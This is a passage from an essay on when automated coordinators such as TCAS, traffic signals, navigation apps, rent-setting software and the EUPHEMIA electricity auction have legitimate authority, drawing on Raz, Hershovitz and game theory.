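All 71 people aboard died, 69 of them in the Tupolev. The copilot who had questioned the descent had no official duties on that flight. TCAS never reversed its instructions because it could do so only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending at almost the same altitude. According to Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped to evaluate it, a change proposed in 2004 addressed weaknesses in how TCAS reverses its instructions when one aircraft does not follow them. The FAA describes version 7.1 as improving reversals when one aircraft chases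 another up or down.

Either source of instructions would probably have saved both aircraft if both crews had relied on it. If both had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If both had ignored it, the Boeing would have stayed at about 36,000 feet and the Tupolev, which had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, would have passed underneath. The Tupolev's crew obeyed a human controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart.

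### The rule on conflicting instructions

The Tupolev crew's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. It only recommended following an advisory, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvring against one. The BFU found similar contradictions in the documents of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards. ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left the choice of action to their "best judgement".

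Training guidance from 1997 had given a clearer answer, though in a less prominent place. It said that pilots should follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter sent to governments eight weeks after the collision, cited this guidance and asked them to put it into their own rules and their airlines' manuals, explaining that a controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction.

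The Japanese investigators had asked ICAO to put the same principle in its operating procedures. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), governments widely supported the change, and ICAO's council approved it for use from 2003. Under ICAO's revised *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots must respond to a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre the opposite way. They may refuse if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about stalling, wind shear or the ground take precedence. A separate rule, already in force at the time of the Überlingen collision, forbids a controller to interfere once a pilot has reported following an advisory.

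EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a later encounter between an Airbus A320 and a Boeing 737 in which the controller's instructions again conflicted with TCAS. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart.

### Whether TCAS has authority over pilots

Both crews in an encounter want to avoid a collision and have little reason to care which of them climbs. An unexpected climb uses some fuel and may cause minor disruption on board, but the aircraft is soon back at its old altitude, so the crew that climbs has no reason to resent the other crew's descent. Drivers at a crossing, by contrast, would each rather go first.

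They also have no time to work out a solution themselves. The Tupolev's crew should have started to respond to the advisory within five seconds, but they were still discussing it after seven, when the controller interrupted them. The navigator thought the Boeing would pass beneath them, but the BFU concluded that nobody could reliably judge its height by eye on such a dark night. The burden of deciding for oneself was one of Raz's grounds for authority, and it is rarely as great as it is here.

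TCAS can fairly be described as an expert when the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS. It then has nothing to coordinate with, so its authority comes from better measurements and faster arithmetic. When both aircraft have TCAS, it also coordinates which way each one goes, which even two crews with perfect eyesight would need because each would have to know what the other was about to do.

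How much a crew gains by obeying depends on what the other crew does. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 35 seconds from meeting. A crew that takes five seconds to respond and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute will move 750 feet in the time left (ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate). The table shows the resulting vertical distance between the aircraft.

| | Other crew descends | Other crew stays level | Other crew climbs |
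|---|---|---|---|
| **This crew climbs** | 1,500 ft | 750 ft | 0 ft |
| **This crew stays level** | 750 ft | 0 ft | 750 ft |
| **This crew descends** | 0 ft | 750 ft | 1,500 ft |

When TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, each does best by following its instruction if the other does too, so the pair of instructions meets Aumann's obedience condition. The 747's captain and the Tupolev's crew were in the bottom left corner of the table, although the captain, at least, believed that the other aircraft was staying level.

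A crew that ignores TCAS also endangers the other aircraft more than a crew without it. According to ICAO's training guidance, an equipped aircraft whose crew do not respond restricts the choices open to the other aircraft's unit. If the first aircraft were unequipped, that unit could pick whichever direction looked best. The other crew therefore have a serious complaint, because they are relying on a signal from the first aircraft's own equipment that is, in effect, a promise. That complaint holds whether or not TCAS has any authority, just as the neighbours could complain about the household that plugged in its car early.

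The public rule turns good reasons to follow TCAS into something more like a duty. On the night of the collision, the Tupolev's crew would have complied better with their own reasons by treating TCAS as binding, which is the condition for authority in Raz's normal justification thesis. But they could hardly have been confident of that while the controller came first in their manual. Since 2003, crews have been able to expect crews elsewhere to follow the same rule. The rule also gives TCAS transmitted authority, because the governments that adopt it already have the power to regulate their airspace.

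They could have told crews to put the controller first instead, and if every crew had always done so, the two accidents would probably not have happened. But TCAS exists for when the controller has already made a mistake or run out of time, and a controller has to reach the crews one at a time over a radio channel that may be busy. These are good reasons to put TCAS first, but it mattered even more that every crew follow the same rule.

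The salience objection applies here too, since the rule may only have made TCAS the instruction that pilots expect one another to follow. But a pilot who thinks about the rule this way has to check each time whether the other crew are likely to comply, and there isn't time. Here, unlike at an empty junction, people clearly do better by treating an instruction as settled. The BFU thought that pilots should always follow a resolution advisory, but ICAO's revised procedures kept a clause about pilots' best judgement, so in practice the rule works as a very strong presumption with a short list of exceptions.

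TCAS also restricts pilots very little. In most encounters it directs a crew for less than a minute, and it controls only how fast they climb or descend, not where they are going or who lands first. Pilots must deviate no further than the advisory requires and then go back to following the controller. Losing the choice of whether to descend does not make anyone's life less their own, so TCAS easily meets Raz's independence condition.

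### What other coordinators lack

A traffic signal has several of the same advantages as collision avoidance, including legal backing and a narrow scope. The charging schedule for households that share a transformer is less like collision avoidance, because the households have hours to discuss it. They can object to a late slot, ask why they got it and propose taking turns, so the operator can't demand obedience on the grounds that there is no time to argue. A navigation service is even less similar. No public rule requires drivers to follow it, it directs whole journeys, and a driver may get home sooner by ignoring it.

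A legislature can close some of these gaps by passing a rule, and engineers can close others by limiting what a system controls, but it is much harder to give people the same interest in the outcome. Suppose a manufacturer sold airlines a version of TCAS that always kept its own aircraft level and made the other one move. It might prevent just as many collisions, but crews without it would have good reason to ask why they should always give way. Pilots don't have to ask that about the existing TCAS, because it gives neither crew a lasting advantage. People do have reason to ask it about most systems that allocate road space, electricity or school places.

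## When the coordinator's solution costs some people more than others

Suppose 1,000 people drive from a suburb into a city every morning and can take either of two routes. The highway always takes 60 minutes. The shortcut is narrow and slows down as it fills. Its travel time is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do and 60 if they all do.

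Left alone, all the drivers take the shortcut. As long as anyone is on the highway, the shortcut takes less than an hour, so nobody has a reason to choose the highway. Everyone's journey then takes 60 minutes, and the shortcut saves nobody any time. If a navigation service sent 500 drivers along each route, the average would fall to 45 minutes. No other split gives a lower average, because with a share x of the drivers on the shortcut, the average journey takes 60x² + 60(1 − x) minutes, which is lowest when x is one half.

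But the 500 drivers on the highway still need an hour, and any one of them could save 30 minutes by ignoring the service. The split therefore fails Aumann's obedience condition. Unlike drivers at a crossing, these drivers gain the most by disobeying when everyone else obeys, which makes this a collective action problem.

One disobedient driver does little damage. An extra car slows the shortcut by 3.6 seconds for each of the 500 drivers already on it, which adds up to the half hour that the disobedient driver saves. But if 300 drivers disobey, the shortcut takes 48 minutes and the average trip rises above 50 minutes. This delays the drivers whom the service sent down the shortcut, but not those who stay on the highway.

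Compared with no coordination, the even split leaves nobody worse off, but all the gain goes to half of the drivers, and the service has to decide which half. It could make everyone's journey equally long only by sending everybody the same way. That would also be a choice, and it would waste 250 hours of people's time every morning.

### Taking turns

If the same 500 people always take the highway, they have no reason to want the service, because their trip takes an hour either way. If the two halves swap routes every day, each driver averages 45 minutes, 15 minutes less than if everyone chose their own route.

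Drivers are still tempted to cheat under rotation, because one who takes the shortcut every day while the others keep to their turns averages 30 minutes. But rotation gives every driver two reasons to comply that the highway drivers lacked under the fixed split. They benefited from other people's restraint the day before, so it would be unfair to refuse when their own turn comes. They would also be worse off if the scheme collapsed.

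Suppose the scheme would collapse for good the day after anyone cheated. A driver who cheats on Monday saves 30 minutes that day. The same driver then loses 30 minutes on Tuesday, which would have been a shortcut day, and another 30 every second working day after that. If δ is the value the driver puts on a minute tomorrow compared with a minute today, cheating does not pay when:

30δ + 30δ³ + 30δ⁵ + … ≥ 30

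This holds when δ, the weight commuters give to tomorrow's journey, is at least about 0.62, and for most commuters it is probably higher. Under the fixed split, the highway drivers would lose nothing from a collapse, so the threat of one could not influence them.

In practice, one cheat among 1,000 drivers would not make the scheme collapse, because nobody would notice a delay of 3.6 seconds. For the same reason, the operator would have to catch cheats itself. A service that tracked its users' phones could cancel a cheat's next two shortcut days, so the cheat would lose an hour after saving half an hour. But the cheat could take the shortcut on those days anyway, so somebody needs a gate or the power to fine people, and a private navigation service usually has neither.

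Rotation also works only where people can change places. Drivers at a junction mostly can't, because someone who lives on the side road arrives from the side road every morning.

### Measured results for traffic signals

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a traffic signal system called Surtrac, which can recalculate a junction's timing every second. Cameras count the approaching vehicles, and a computer at the junction works out the order of green lights that minimises their total delay. It then sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic coming their way.

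In *SURTRAC*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) report testing their own traffic-signal system at nine junctions in the city. They drove the 12 busiest routes through the area at four times of day, usually three times each, first with the old signals and then with Surtrac. Average travel time fell by 26 per cent and waiting time by 41 per cent.

Busier routes counted for more in those averages, and some routes got worse. Eleven of the twelve routes improved at midday, but only eight did in each of the other three periods. Three of the four that got worse in the morning rush involved traffic along Penn Circle, and Smith and colleagues suspected that the old timing plan had been biased. If they were right, keeping the old plan would also have favored some drivers, by preserving an advantage they already had.

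Surtrac counted vehicles, and the pilot had no bus priority, so a bus with forty passengers got no more priority at a light than a car with one person. The developers still listed shorter waits for pedestrians as an improvement to make. When Surtrac expanded to a corridor of 23 junctions, traffic on one avenue moved faster during rush hours but slower at midday.

Google's Project Green Light leaves more of the decision to the city. The company uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend changes to existing signal timings, which the city's engineers can implement. Google (2025) estimated that this could cut stops by up to 30 per cent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 per cent, and said that 18 cities were using it. According to Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the estimates for stops came from the company's own comparison of traffic before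 and after tests in 2022 and 2023, and those for emissions from a model.

The City of Boston reports 21 per cent less delay and 33 per cent fewer unnecessary stops at one junction in its North End. Vancouver started a pilot in July 2026 that will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

The developers, the company and the city each measured a scheme they had a stake in. Their results still make it plausible that better timing saves a lot of time overall. But a figure for a whole junction cannot show whether drivers on the side road now wait longer, and those drivers are the most likely to question the signal's authority.

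### Whether such choices need a fair procedure

A city that sets its signals to minimise the average delay may face objections from people who care more about the longest wait, or about pedestrians. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses a similar difficulty in choosing the values that AI systems should follow. Reasonable people disagree about such questions, so nobody can justify imposing an answer just by proving it correct. One alternative is to justify the choice politically, by giving everyone affected a say.

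Hershovitz's *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) criticizes Raz's test for ignoring how an authority arrives at its directives. That is fine for doctors, because a patient doesn't care whether the doctor read the research or asked a colleague, as long as the treatment is right. But people do care how governments decide, and they object to decisions made behind closed doors even when the decisions are good.

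Hershovitz gives several reasons for this. Nobody is generally better placed than anyone else to settle moral questions that affect everybody, so treating people as equals means letting them take part. A society should also share power fairly, and people with no voice in decisions that shape their lives may become resigned or alienated. Hershovitz concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right".

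He accepts that coordination can justify authority over which side of the road people use, a choice that matters little to anyone. The difficulty arises when a group must make a choice that leaves some members worse off, as when a longer green light for the main road makes side-road drivers wait longer.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Hershovitz quotes, thinks that a fairly made law deserves respect from the people who voted against it. The community needed a common course of action, disagreed about what it should be, and has settled on this law for now. Opponents may campaign to repeal it, but meanwhile they should not ignore it or look for ways around it. This would give a commuter who had voted against the rotation a reason to follow it, even if nobody could catch a cheat. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff bases democratic authority on equality. People who obey the result of an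 egalitarian procedure can live together without letting differences in power settle the terms.

Hershovitz rejects one possible defense of Raz's test, which is that it already accounts for fair procedures because people have reason to respect them. If the test absorbed every consideration that turned out to matter, it would fit whichever theory of legitimacy was true and would rule nothing out. The test is also supposed to concern people's reasons on the matter a directive covers, so a law about medicines passes if people use medicines better by following it. Raz accepted that participation is valuable enough to excuse somewhat worse results, but he thought a democracy's legitimacy still depended on making sound decisions.

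Hershovitz's argument is stronger where more is at stake, as when one person drives an hour every day and a neighbour drives half an hour. Waiting an extra twenty seconds at a junction makes no real difference to someone's life, and a city that voted on every signal would waste far more time than it saved.

A lottery might be enough in many cases. It gives everybody the same chance and prevents the powerful from choosing the winners, so it meets Viehoff's concern about as well as a vote does. But its results are less even than those of taking turns. If each commuter drew a route at random every morning, about one in 17 would get the highway on 14 or more of the month's 20 working days. A published rule, such as first come, first served, may also be enough, because people can check whether the operator is following it.

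But these methods only distribute a burden that somebody has already decided to impose. A draw can settle which 500 people take the highway, but not whether the shortcut should be open to commuters, or whether a full bus should count for more than a car. People who can be held accountable need to decide those questions.

The public could take part without doing the engineering. Steingrüber and Baum divide this kind of decision into finding the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them, and suggest that experts and the public could handle different steps. For example, residents might decide how much a minute's wait on the side road should count, and engineers could then work out the timing. Collecting people's preferences as data does not give them this kind of say. A company whose navigation service learns from users' choices has not asked them, or anyone else, how the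 service should divide the traffic. Steingrüber and Baum point out that crowdsourcing judgements is a way of building values into a system, and that somebody still has to decide whose values to use.

### Traffic on other people's streets

Suppose the shortcut runs through a village, and that until recently none of the commuters knew about it. They all took the highway, and the trip took an hour. Then a navigation app starts showing each of them the fastest route. Within a few weeks they are all driving through the village. The trip still takes an hour, but now 1,000 cars pass the villagers' houses every morning.

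An app that split the traffic evenly would be better for everybody than one that did not, but the villagers would still prefer the way things were before. Suppose the noise and danger from each car are as bad for the villagers, taken together, as 24 minutes of delay. Travel time and harm to the villagers then add up to 60x² + 60(1 − x) + 24x minutes per commuter. This is lowest when x is 0.3, so the app should send 30% of the cars through the village.

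| Cars through the village | Average journey | Harm to villagers, per commuter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 min | 0 min | 60 min |
| 300 | 47.4 min | 7.2 min | 54.6 min |
| 500 | 45 min | 12 min | 57 min |
| 1,000 | 60 min | 24 min | 84 min |

A service that considered only its users would send 200 cars too many, to save each commuter an average of 2.4 minutes. If each car did the villagers as much harm as an hour's delay, the service should send none.

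The figure of 24 minutes is a guess about how to compare one person's sleep with another's commute, so it is the sort of judgement that might call for a fair procedure. But a vote among the commuters, or in the suburb where they live, would not be fair to the villagers. If only the village voted, it would presumably close the road. Hershovitz says that a theory of democratic authority has to answer, among other questions, who belongs to the community that is binding itself. For a road between two towns, the natural answer is a county or national government that both towns elect. A navigation firm can't create such a government, but it can follow its rules.

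### Rent-setting software

In the routing case, the villagers might at least use the app themselves on other days. Rent-setting software makes recommendations only to landlords, while renters pay the higher rents.

RealPage sells American landlords software that recommends rents for their apartments. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products collected confidential data from landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies, and used them to recommend prices to those landlords' competitors. It also alleges that the software contained rules that overrode its ordinary calculations in ways that tended to push rents up.

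Two competing landlords are in the same position as the two households whose supplier asked them to use less electricity. Both landlords would gain if they both kept rents high, but each does better by undercutting the other. A coordinator that stopped the undercutting would solve the landlords' collective action problem but leave renters worse off. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), from a settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, explains that renters often visit several buildings to compare offers. Landlords are more likely to compete for these renters when they can't see one another's confidential data.

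High recommended prices should be hard to sustain, as they were in Rebholz's experiment, because each landlord could fill more apartments by charging a little less. The Justice Department's complaint suggests why rents might have stayed high. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) reports that the complaint alleges RealPage pressed landlords to accept recommendations automatically, and that landlords who rejected one had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan.

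The Council, which advised the White House, estimated that coordination cost renters in affected buildings an average of $70 a month, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. It called the total a lower bound, because landlords who don't use the software can also charge more when their competitors do. But the Council assumed that rents in those buildings reflected coordination. A RealPage spokeswoman called the analysis "riddled with flawed assumptions" in Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025).

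Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested that assumption with data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They found that the software made rents more responsive to demand. During the 2008 to 2010 recession, buildings that used it had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings, while in the later recovery they had higher rents and more empty apartments.

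As more buildings in a neighbourhood adopted the same program, rents were higher and occupancy lower, whereas responsiveness alone should have moved both in the same direction. A further test, based on a model of what renters would pay, favoured the view that landlords with the same program priced as if to maximise their joint profits, but found no significant sign of this between landlords with different programs. The paper estimates the extra cost at $25 a month per apartment in 2019, though slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) give $53. They stress that they observed prices, not an agreement, and did not judge whether anyone broke the law.

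Even rents that look jointly set might have been set independently, since better information can change what each landlord charges. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, use a concept related to Aumann's correlated equilibrium to distinguish independent pricing from coordination. They work out which prices could arise if every landlord did what was best for itself given some shared information. Prices outside that range would require another explanation, such as landlords expecting others to punish anyone who undercut them.

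RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). Under the settlement, its software may generally no longer use competitors' confidential data when recommending prices. The company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. RealPage also may not make its recommendations hard for landlords to reject, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years. In Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'*, one critic argued that the deal would encourage algorithmic price-fixing across the economy.

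A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, but North Carolina's own case continues, WSOC-TV reported. RealPage argues that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate class action that renters had brought against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and none of the settlements decided whether anyone had broken the law.

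### Whether gains for subjects can justify harm to outsiders

If the allegations are true, landlords made more money by following the software's recommendations than by setting rents alone. That does not give the software authority under Raz's test, because landlords also have a moral reason not to join together to overcharge people who need somewhere to live, and following the recommendations makes them worse at acting on it.

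A landlord acting alone can fairly defend charging what people will pay by saying that renters are free to look elsewhere. That defence is much weaker when the landlord down the street is following the same program, because renters who look elsewhere will find much the same price.

The same is true of the village. Each of 500 commuters may drive through it without wronging anybody. But the service that sends them all there creates more traffic than any single driver could, so it needs a justification for the combined traffic as well as for each car.

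Fairness among subjects can't provide that justification. A landlord who undercuts the others takes advantage of their restraint, like the household that charged its car out of turn. But the other landlords have no right to complain, because none of them was entitled to high rents. A scheme has to be acceptable in other respects before its members owe one another compliance.

A coordinator can harm outsiders without losing its authority. Almost any change to a city's traffic makes some street noisier, and the residents may have to accept the noise if a body that represents them made the decision or if they gain enough from the change in other ways. Renters have some reason to welcome software that cuts rents quickly in a recession, but not its use of competitors' confidential data to keep rents up. The federal settlement roughly follows this distinction. It lets landlords keep a program that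 responds to demand for their own apartments, but the program may no longer base its recommendations on competitors' current nonpublic rents.

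## Markets and power grids: coordination by price and by command

When electricity is short on a winter evening, a supplier can raise the price, and each household decides whether to put off running the dryer. A grid operator can also order a power station to produce more. Either method can relieve the shortage, but only the order is a directive, because a household that runs the dryer despite the higher price isn't disobeying anyone.

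Electricity systems need both methods, because supply has to match demand at every moment and a power line can carry only so much.

### Two power stations and a line

Suppose buyers need 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour. Plant A offers 60 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour and plant B offers 60 MW at €50, and each offer equals the plant's running cost. The cheapest solution is to run A at full output and take the other 40 MW from B. Buyers then pay both plants €50 per megawatt-hour, because any further power would have to come from B. Buyers pay €5,000 in total, A makes a €1,800 profit, and B breaks even.

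At €50, A profits most by running at full capacity. B breaks even on each megawatt-hour, so the price gives it no reason to produce the 40 MW that balances the system rather than 60 MW or none. The market operator therefore has to tell B how much of its offer the buyers have accepted. Electricity auctions coordinate generators through a schedule as well as a price.

Now suppose that all the buyers are near B and that the line from A carries only 50 MW. A must hold back 10 MW and B must supply 50, which raises the cost of production from €3,200 to €3,500. If each end of the line has its own price, the price at A's end falls to €20, because A has spare capacity and could serve an extra customer there at that cost. The price at B's end stays at €50. Buyers still pay €5,000, but A receives €1,000 and B €2,500. The remaining €1,500, called congestion rent, normally goes to the operators of the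 line.

A loses nothing by holding back at a price of €20. But if both ends of the line are in one pricing zone, they must have the same price. At €50, A would make €30 on every megawatt-hour, so it would sell all 60, which would overload the line. The grid operator then has to order A to produce 10 MW less and B to produce 10 MW more, which engineers call redispatch. Obeying costs A €300 in that hour unless the operator compensates it. Whether A responds to a price or an order therefore depends on where someone drew the zone boundary.

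### How EUPHEMIA sets prices and schedules

European power exchanges use a program called EUPHEMIA to run this kind of calculation every day for the next day's electricity. The shared market covers 27 countries and traded about 1,900 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the *CACM Annual Report 2025* from the NEMO Committee, the exchanges' joint body.

Firms normally send their bids to an exchange by noon, and grid operators supply the network's limits. According to PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024), the EUPHEMIA algorithm then looks for the set of bids to accept that gives the largest economic surplus within those limits. The surplus is what buyers would have paid above the price, plus what sellers receive above what they asked, plus the congestion rent.

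The difficulty comes from bids that the program must accept in full or reject, which suit power stations that cannot run at low output. Another version of the example omits the line and adds plant C, which offers exactly 50 MW at €40. Since demand is fixed, maximizing surplus means minimizing cost.

| Treatment of C's offer | A | B | C | Cost | Price | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept part of it | 60 MW | 0 | 40 MW | €2,800 | €40 | No, C offered all or nothing |
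| Accept all of it | 50 MW | 0 | 50 MW | €3,000 | €20 | No, C would run at a loss |
| Reject it | 60 MW | 40 MW | 0 | €3,200 | €50 | Yes |

Roughly, EUPHEMIA first solves the problem as if every bid could be split, which sets an upper limit on how good a solution can be. It then tries accepting and rejecting the bids that cannot be split, and checks whether any price fits each combination. Accepting all of C's offer would leave A with spare power, so the price would have to be €20, and the rules forbid making C sell at half of what it asked. The program therefore rejects C, although C would have been willing to sell at the final price of €50.

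C's owner cannot tell from the price whether to start up. If C started up because the price was €50, the system would have 150 MW of supply for 100 MW of demand. C's owner is somewhat like the commuters whom the navigation service sent along the highway, since the owner would gain by departing from the plan if C's power could be sold at the published price. But the rule that shuts C out also guarantees that the auction will never make it run at a loss, so its owner has reason to accept it.

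A real auction has too many combinations to try them all. EUPHEMIA discards whole groups that cannot beat the best solution so far, takes shortcuts in hard cases and stops when its time runs out, so its answer may not be the best one. The time limit was 12 minutes in 2024, and the exchanges have since extended it. The work has also grown, because the shared market, called the Single Day-Ahead Coupling, moved to 15-minute trading periods for delivery from 1 October 2025 (SDAC 2025). A 24-hour day now has 96 prices in each zone.

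The exchanges and grid operators then confirm the results, and each firm learns what it has bought or sold. A firm that has sold power must deliver it or pay for the shortfall.

### Who makes the market's rules

The exchanges cannot change EUPHEMIA's basic requirements on their own. Under an EU regulation of 2015, they draw up a proposal in cooperation with the grid operators, and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, then approves it (ACER, *Decision No 11/2024*, 2024). ACER approved the first proposal in 2018 and amendments in 2020 and 2024. According to ACER (2026), the exchanges proposed further changes on 21 July 2026, mainly to the auctions that follow the day-ahead one. Anyone could comment until the end of August, and ACER expects to decide by 21 January 2027. Separate rules govern the highest and lowest prices that the market allows, and ACER (2026) approved changes to those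 in February.

Some of the rules settle questions of fairness. Suppose power is so short that the price hits its ceiling in two zones. Without sharing, buyers in one zone would be 100 MW short of the 1,000 MW they want at any price, and buyers in the other would be 200 MW short of 500 MW. If both zones have agreed to share shortages and the lines allow it, EUPHEMIA moves 100 MW from the larger zone to the smaller, so that each goes without 20 per cent. Somebody chose equal percentages, which nothing about electricity requires, and a regulator can be asked to defend that choice.

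The exchanges also have to coordinate with one another, since they must all use the same version of the market on the same day. In spring 2025, according to Argus, eleven were ready to introduce the 15-minute periods in June, but EPEX SPOT, a large exchange based in France, planned to vote against the date because of "too many failures in testing". The change took place in the autumn instead.

A draft revision of the EU regulation would put a new body in charge of the shared market. The NEMO Committee objects that the present system works and that regulators already have simulation tools, access to data and full rights to audit it. EPEX SPOT (2026) has proposed a joint office of exchanges and grid operators instead.

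### The day Germany had two prices

On the morning of 25 June 2024, EPEX SPOT installed an upgrade that made its trading system unavailable to customers. Engineers switched the new feature off, but firms still had trouble connecting. According to the official report, SDAC (2024), the exchanges extended bidding by 20 minutes, to 12:20, but this did not solve the problem. At 13:05 the deadline passed, and the rest of the market had to go ahead without EPEX SPOT's bids.

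The Nordic and Baltic countries split off, held their own auction and published the results at 17:40. In Germany, France and several neighbouring countries, the other exchanges stayed in the shared market and published their results at about 14:00, while EPEX SPOT held a separate auction in each zone and published at 15:06. Each of those zones therefore had two prices for the same electricity.

EPEX SPOT's German auction had only its own customers' bids to match and could not draw on supply from across the border, which probably explains much of what happened to the price. It averaged €492 per megawatt-hour over the day, according to Axpo's *Weather and politics strong drivers of energy markets*. Most countries' average price for the whole of 2025 was between €60 and €120. (Axpo, an energy company, blamed a power cut. EPEX SPOT's *Rectification following false news reports* (2024) traces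 that story to a notice about an incident more than a decade earlier.)

The grid was never in danger, and SDAC reports that the shared computer system worked as it should, but people had more trouble. The organisation that auctions cross-border capacity in such emergencies received a message naming the wrong connections, and some of its auctions started late. Grid operators paid nearly €1 million to compensate firms that held long-term rights to send power between Denmark and its neighbours.

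This was the sixth partial separation in more than 3,700 daily sessions since 2014. EXAA's *SDAC Partial Decoupling on the 10 of May* (2022) records an earlier one, in which a technical fault cut off Slovakia. There were none in 2025, but on 7 October, a week after the 15-minute periods began, one exchange's software could not load the results because they contained unexpected negative quantities. The preliminary results came an hour late, and MCSC's *Update on SDAC and SIDC* (2025) says traders received a warning that the whole market might separate.

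The auctions held closer to delivery fail more often. SIDC (2026) describes a case in January 2026 in which the results of a safety check by Spain's grid operator were missing. The exchanges and grid operators also prepare for worse failures. In May 2026 they invited traders to rehearse a complete separation the following month (EXAA, *SDAC Full-Decoupling training session 03.06.2026*, 2026).

### Whether a price can bind anyone

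Two different prices for the same German electricity could not both have measured its scarcity correctly, yet each determined what firms owed on the exchange where they had bid. A buyer on EPEX SPOT could not refuse to pay because another exchange had arrived at a different price. On an ordinary day, too, a firm that later found a better solution than EUPHEMIA had found within its time limit would still owe the published price.

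A price can be authoritative for people who have agreed to trade at whatever price the auction produces. They accept the result instead of arguing about what the price should have been, much as players accept an umpire's call. For everyone else, the price is only a fact about what electricity costs. A factory might shut for the day when the price is €492 because that is its best option, but it wouldn't be disobeying anyone if it stayed open.

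The number has this force because of the rules under which firms bid. These include the rules that make bids binding, reject C and separate the market, and EU law backs them as traffic law backs a signal. If anything in the market has authority, it is these rules and the bodies that make them. They do fairly well on Raz's test, because no plant could safely set its output by bargaining with every other plant whose power uses the same lines, and most plants do better by treating the schedule as settled. Consent strengthens the case for their authority, at least over firms that could reasonably have stayed out.

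A redispatch order is easier to classify, because it is a direct instruction to a plant. The case for obeying it resembles the case for obeying TCAS. The grid operator can see flows that the plant cannot, there may be little time, and a plant that ignores the order can overload a line on which others depend. The main difference is that Plant A gives up €300 by obeying, and so has a reason to argue, while a pilot who climbs on instruction gives up almost nothing. Compensation removes that reason, leaving A with much the same interest in obeying as a pilot has.

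### What learned models do in control rooms

If a grid operator's orders bind power stations, it matters how the operator decides on them. Sources from 2025 and 2026 describe learned models being used mostly for forecasting and advice. Some software does directly adjust generators every few seconds, but engineers built that kind of system on written formulas decades before current models existed.

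The most detailed account is Koster's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), based partly on observing the control room of TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. TenneT uses an AI tool, GridOptions, to analyse overloaded parts of the network and recommend ways to relieve them. Control room operators decide what to do. Koster describes such tools as still limited to assistance, with recommendations passing only from the tool to the person.

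Other examples are similar or more modest. Verdict reports that Hydro-Québec has successfully used an AI model to forecast demand. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) presents a tool from an American national laboratory that applies an AI model to control-room alarms. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), a conference notice about AI entering operations at California's grid operator, says that market-ready uses had previously been limited to easy ones such as chatbots. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the grid software company OATI, rightly cautions that a single wrong recommendation could spread into an outage.

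Advice can still come close to control. Koster found operators working with narrower safety margins and information scattered across many systems. Suppose a tool makes forty recommendations in a shift, and the operator accepts them all but has time to check only five. The order that reaches plant A has the same legal force as before, and A's owner cannot tell the difference, but only the tool has compared the alternatives for most of the orders. The operator is still answerable for them, though how much that accountability means depends on whether the operator could realistically have rejected the recommendations.

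A good tool might also reduce the number of orders. Operators can sometimes relieve a line by reconnecting equipment at a substation so that power takes another path. Koster notes that redispatch and cutting a plant's output are often worse options. If GridOptions finds a suitable reconnection, plant A can keep producing without receiving an order.

### If a learned system set the prices

EUPHEMIA is a hand-written optimisation program, and the effect of replacing part of it with a learned model would depend on the part. A model trained on thousands of past auctions might immediately predict that C's offer must be rejected. How it reached that prediction would hardly matter, because anyone with the bids could check that supply met demand, no line was overloaded and no plant was selling below its offer. Proving that no better solution existed would be harder, but EUPHEMIA already uses shortcuts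 that leave this unproven. The result would bind firms for the same reasons as today.

If a model produced prices and schedules directly, without a stated objective and rules to check them against, its decisions could be harder to explain and firms would bid differently. At present, C's owner can be given a short and complete explanation that accepting the offer would have pushed the price down to €20. The operator of a learned system might be able to say only that the model had left C out. If the model learned from past auctions that A would run for €20, it might also start paying A €21 when B was getting €50. A would then have good reason to hide its costs, and the auction would lose information it depends on.

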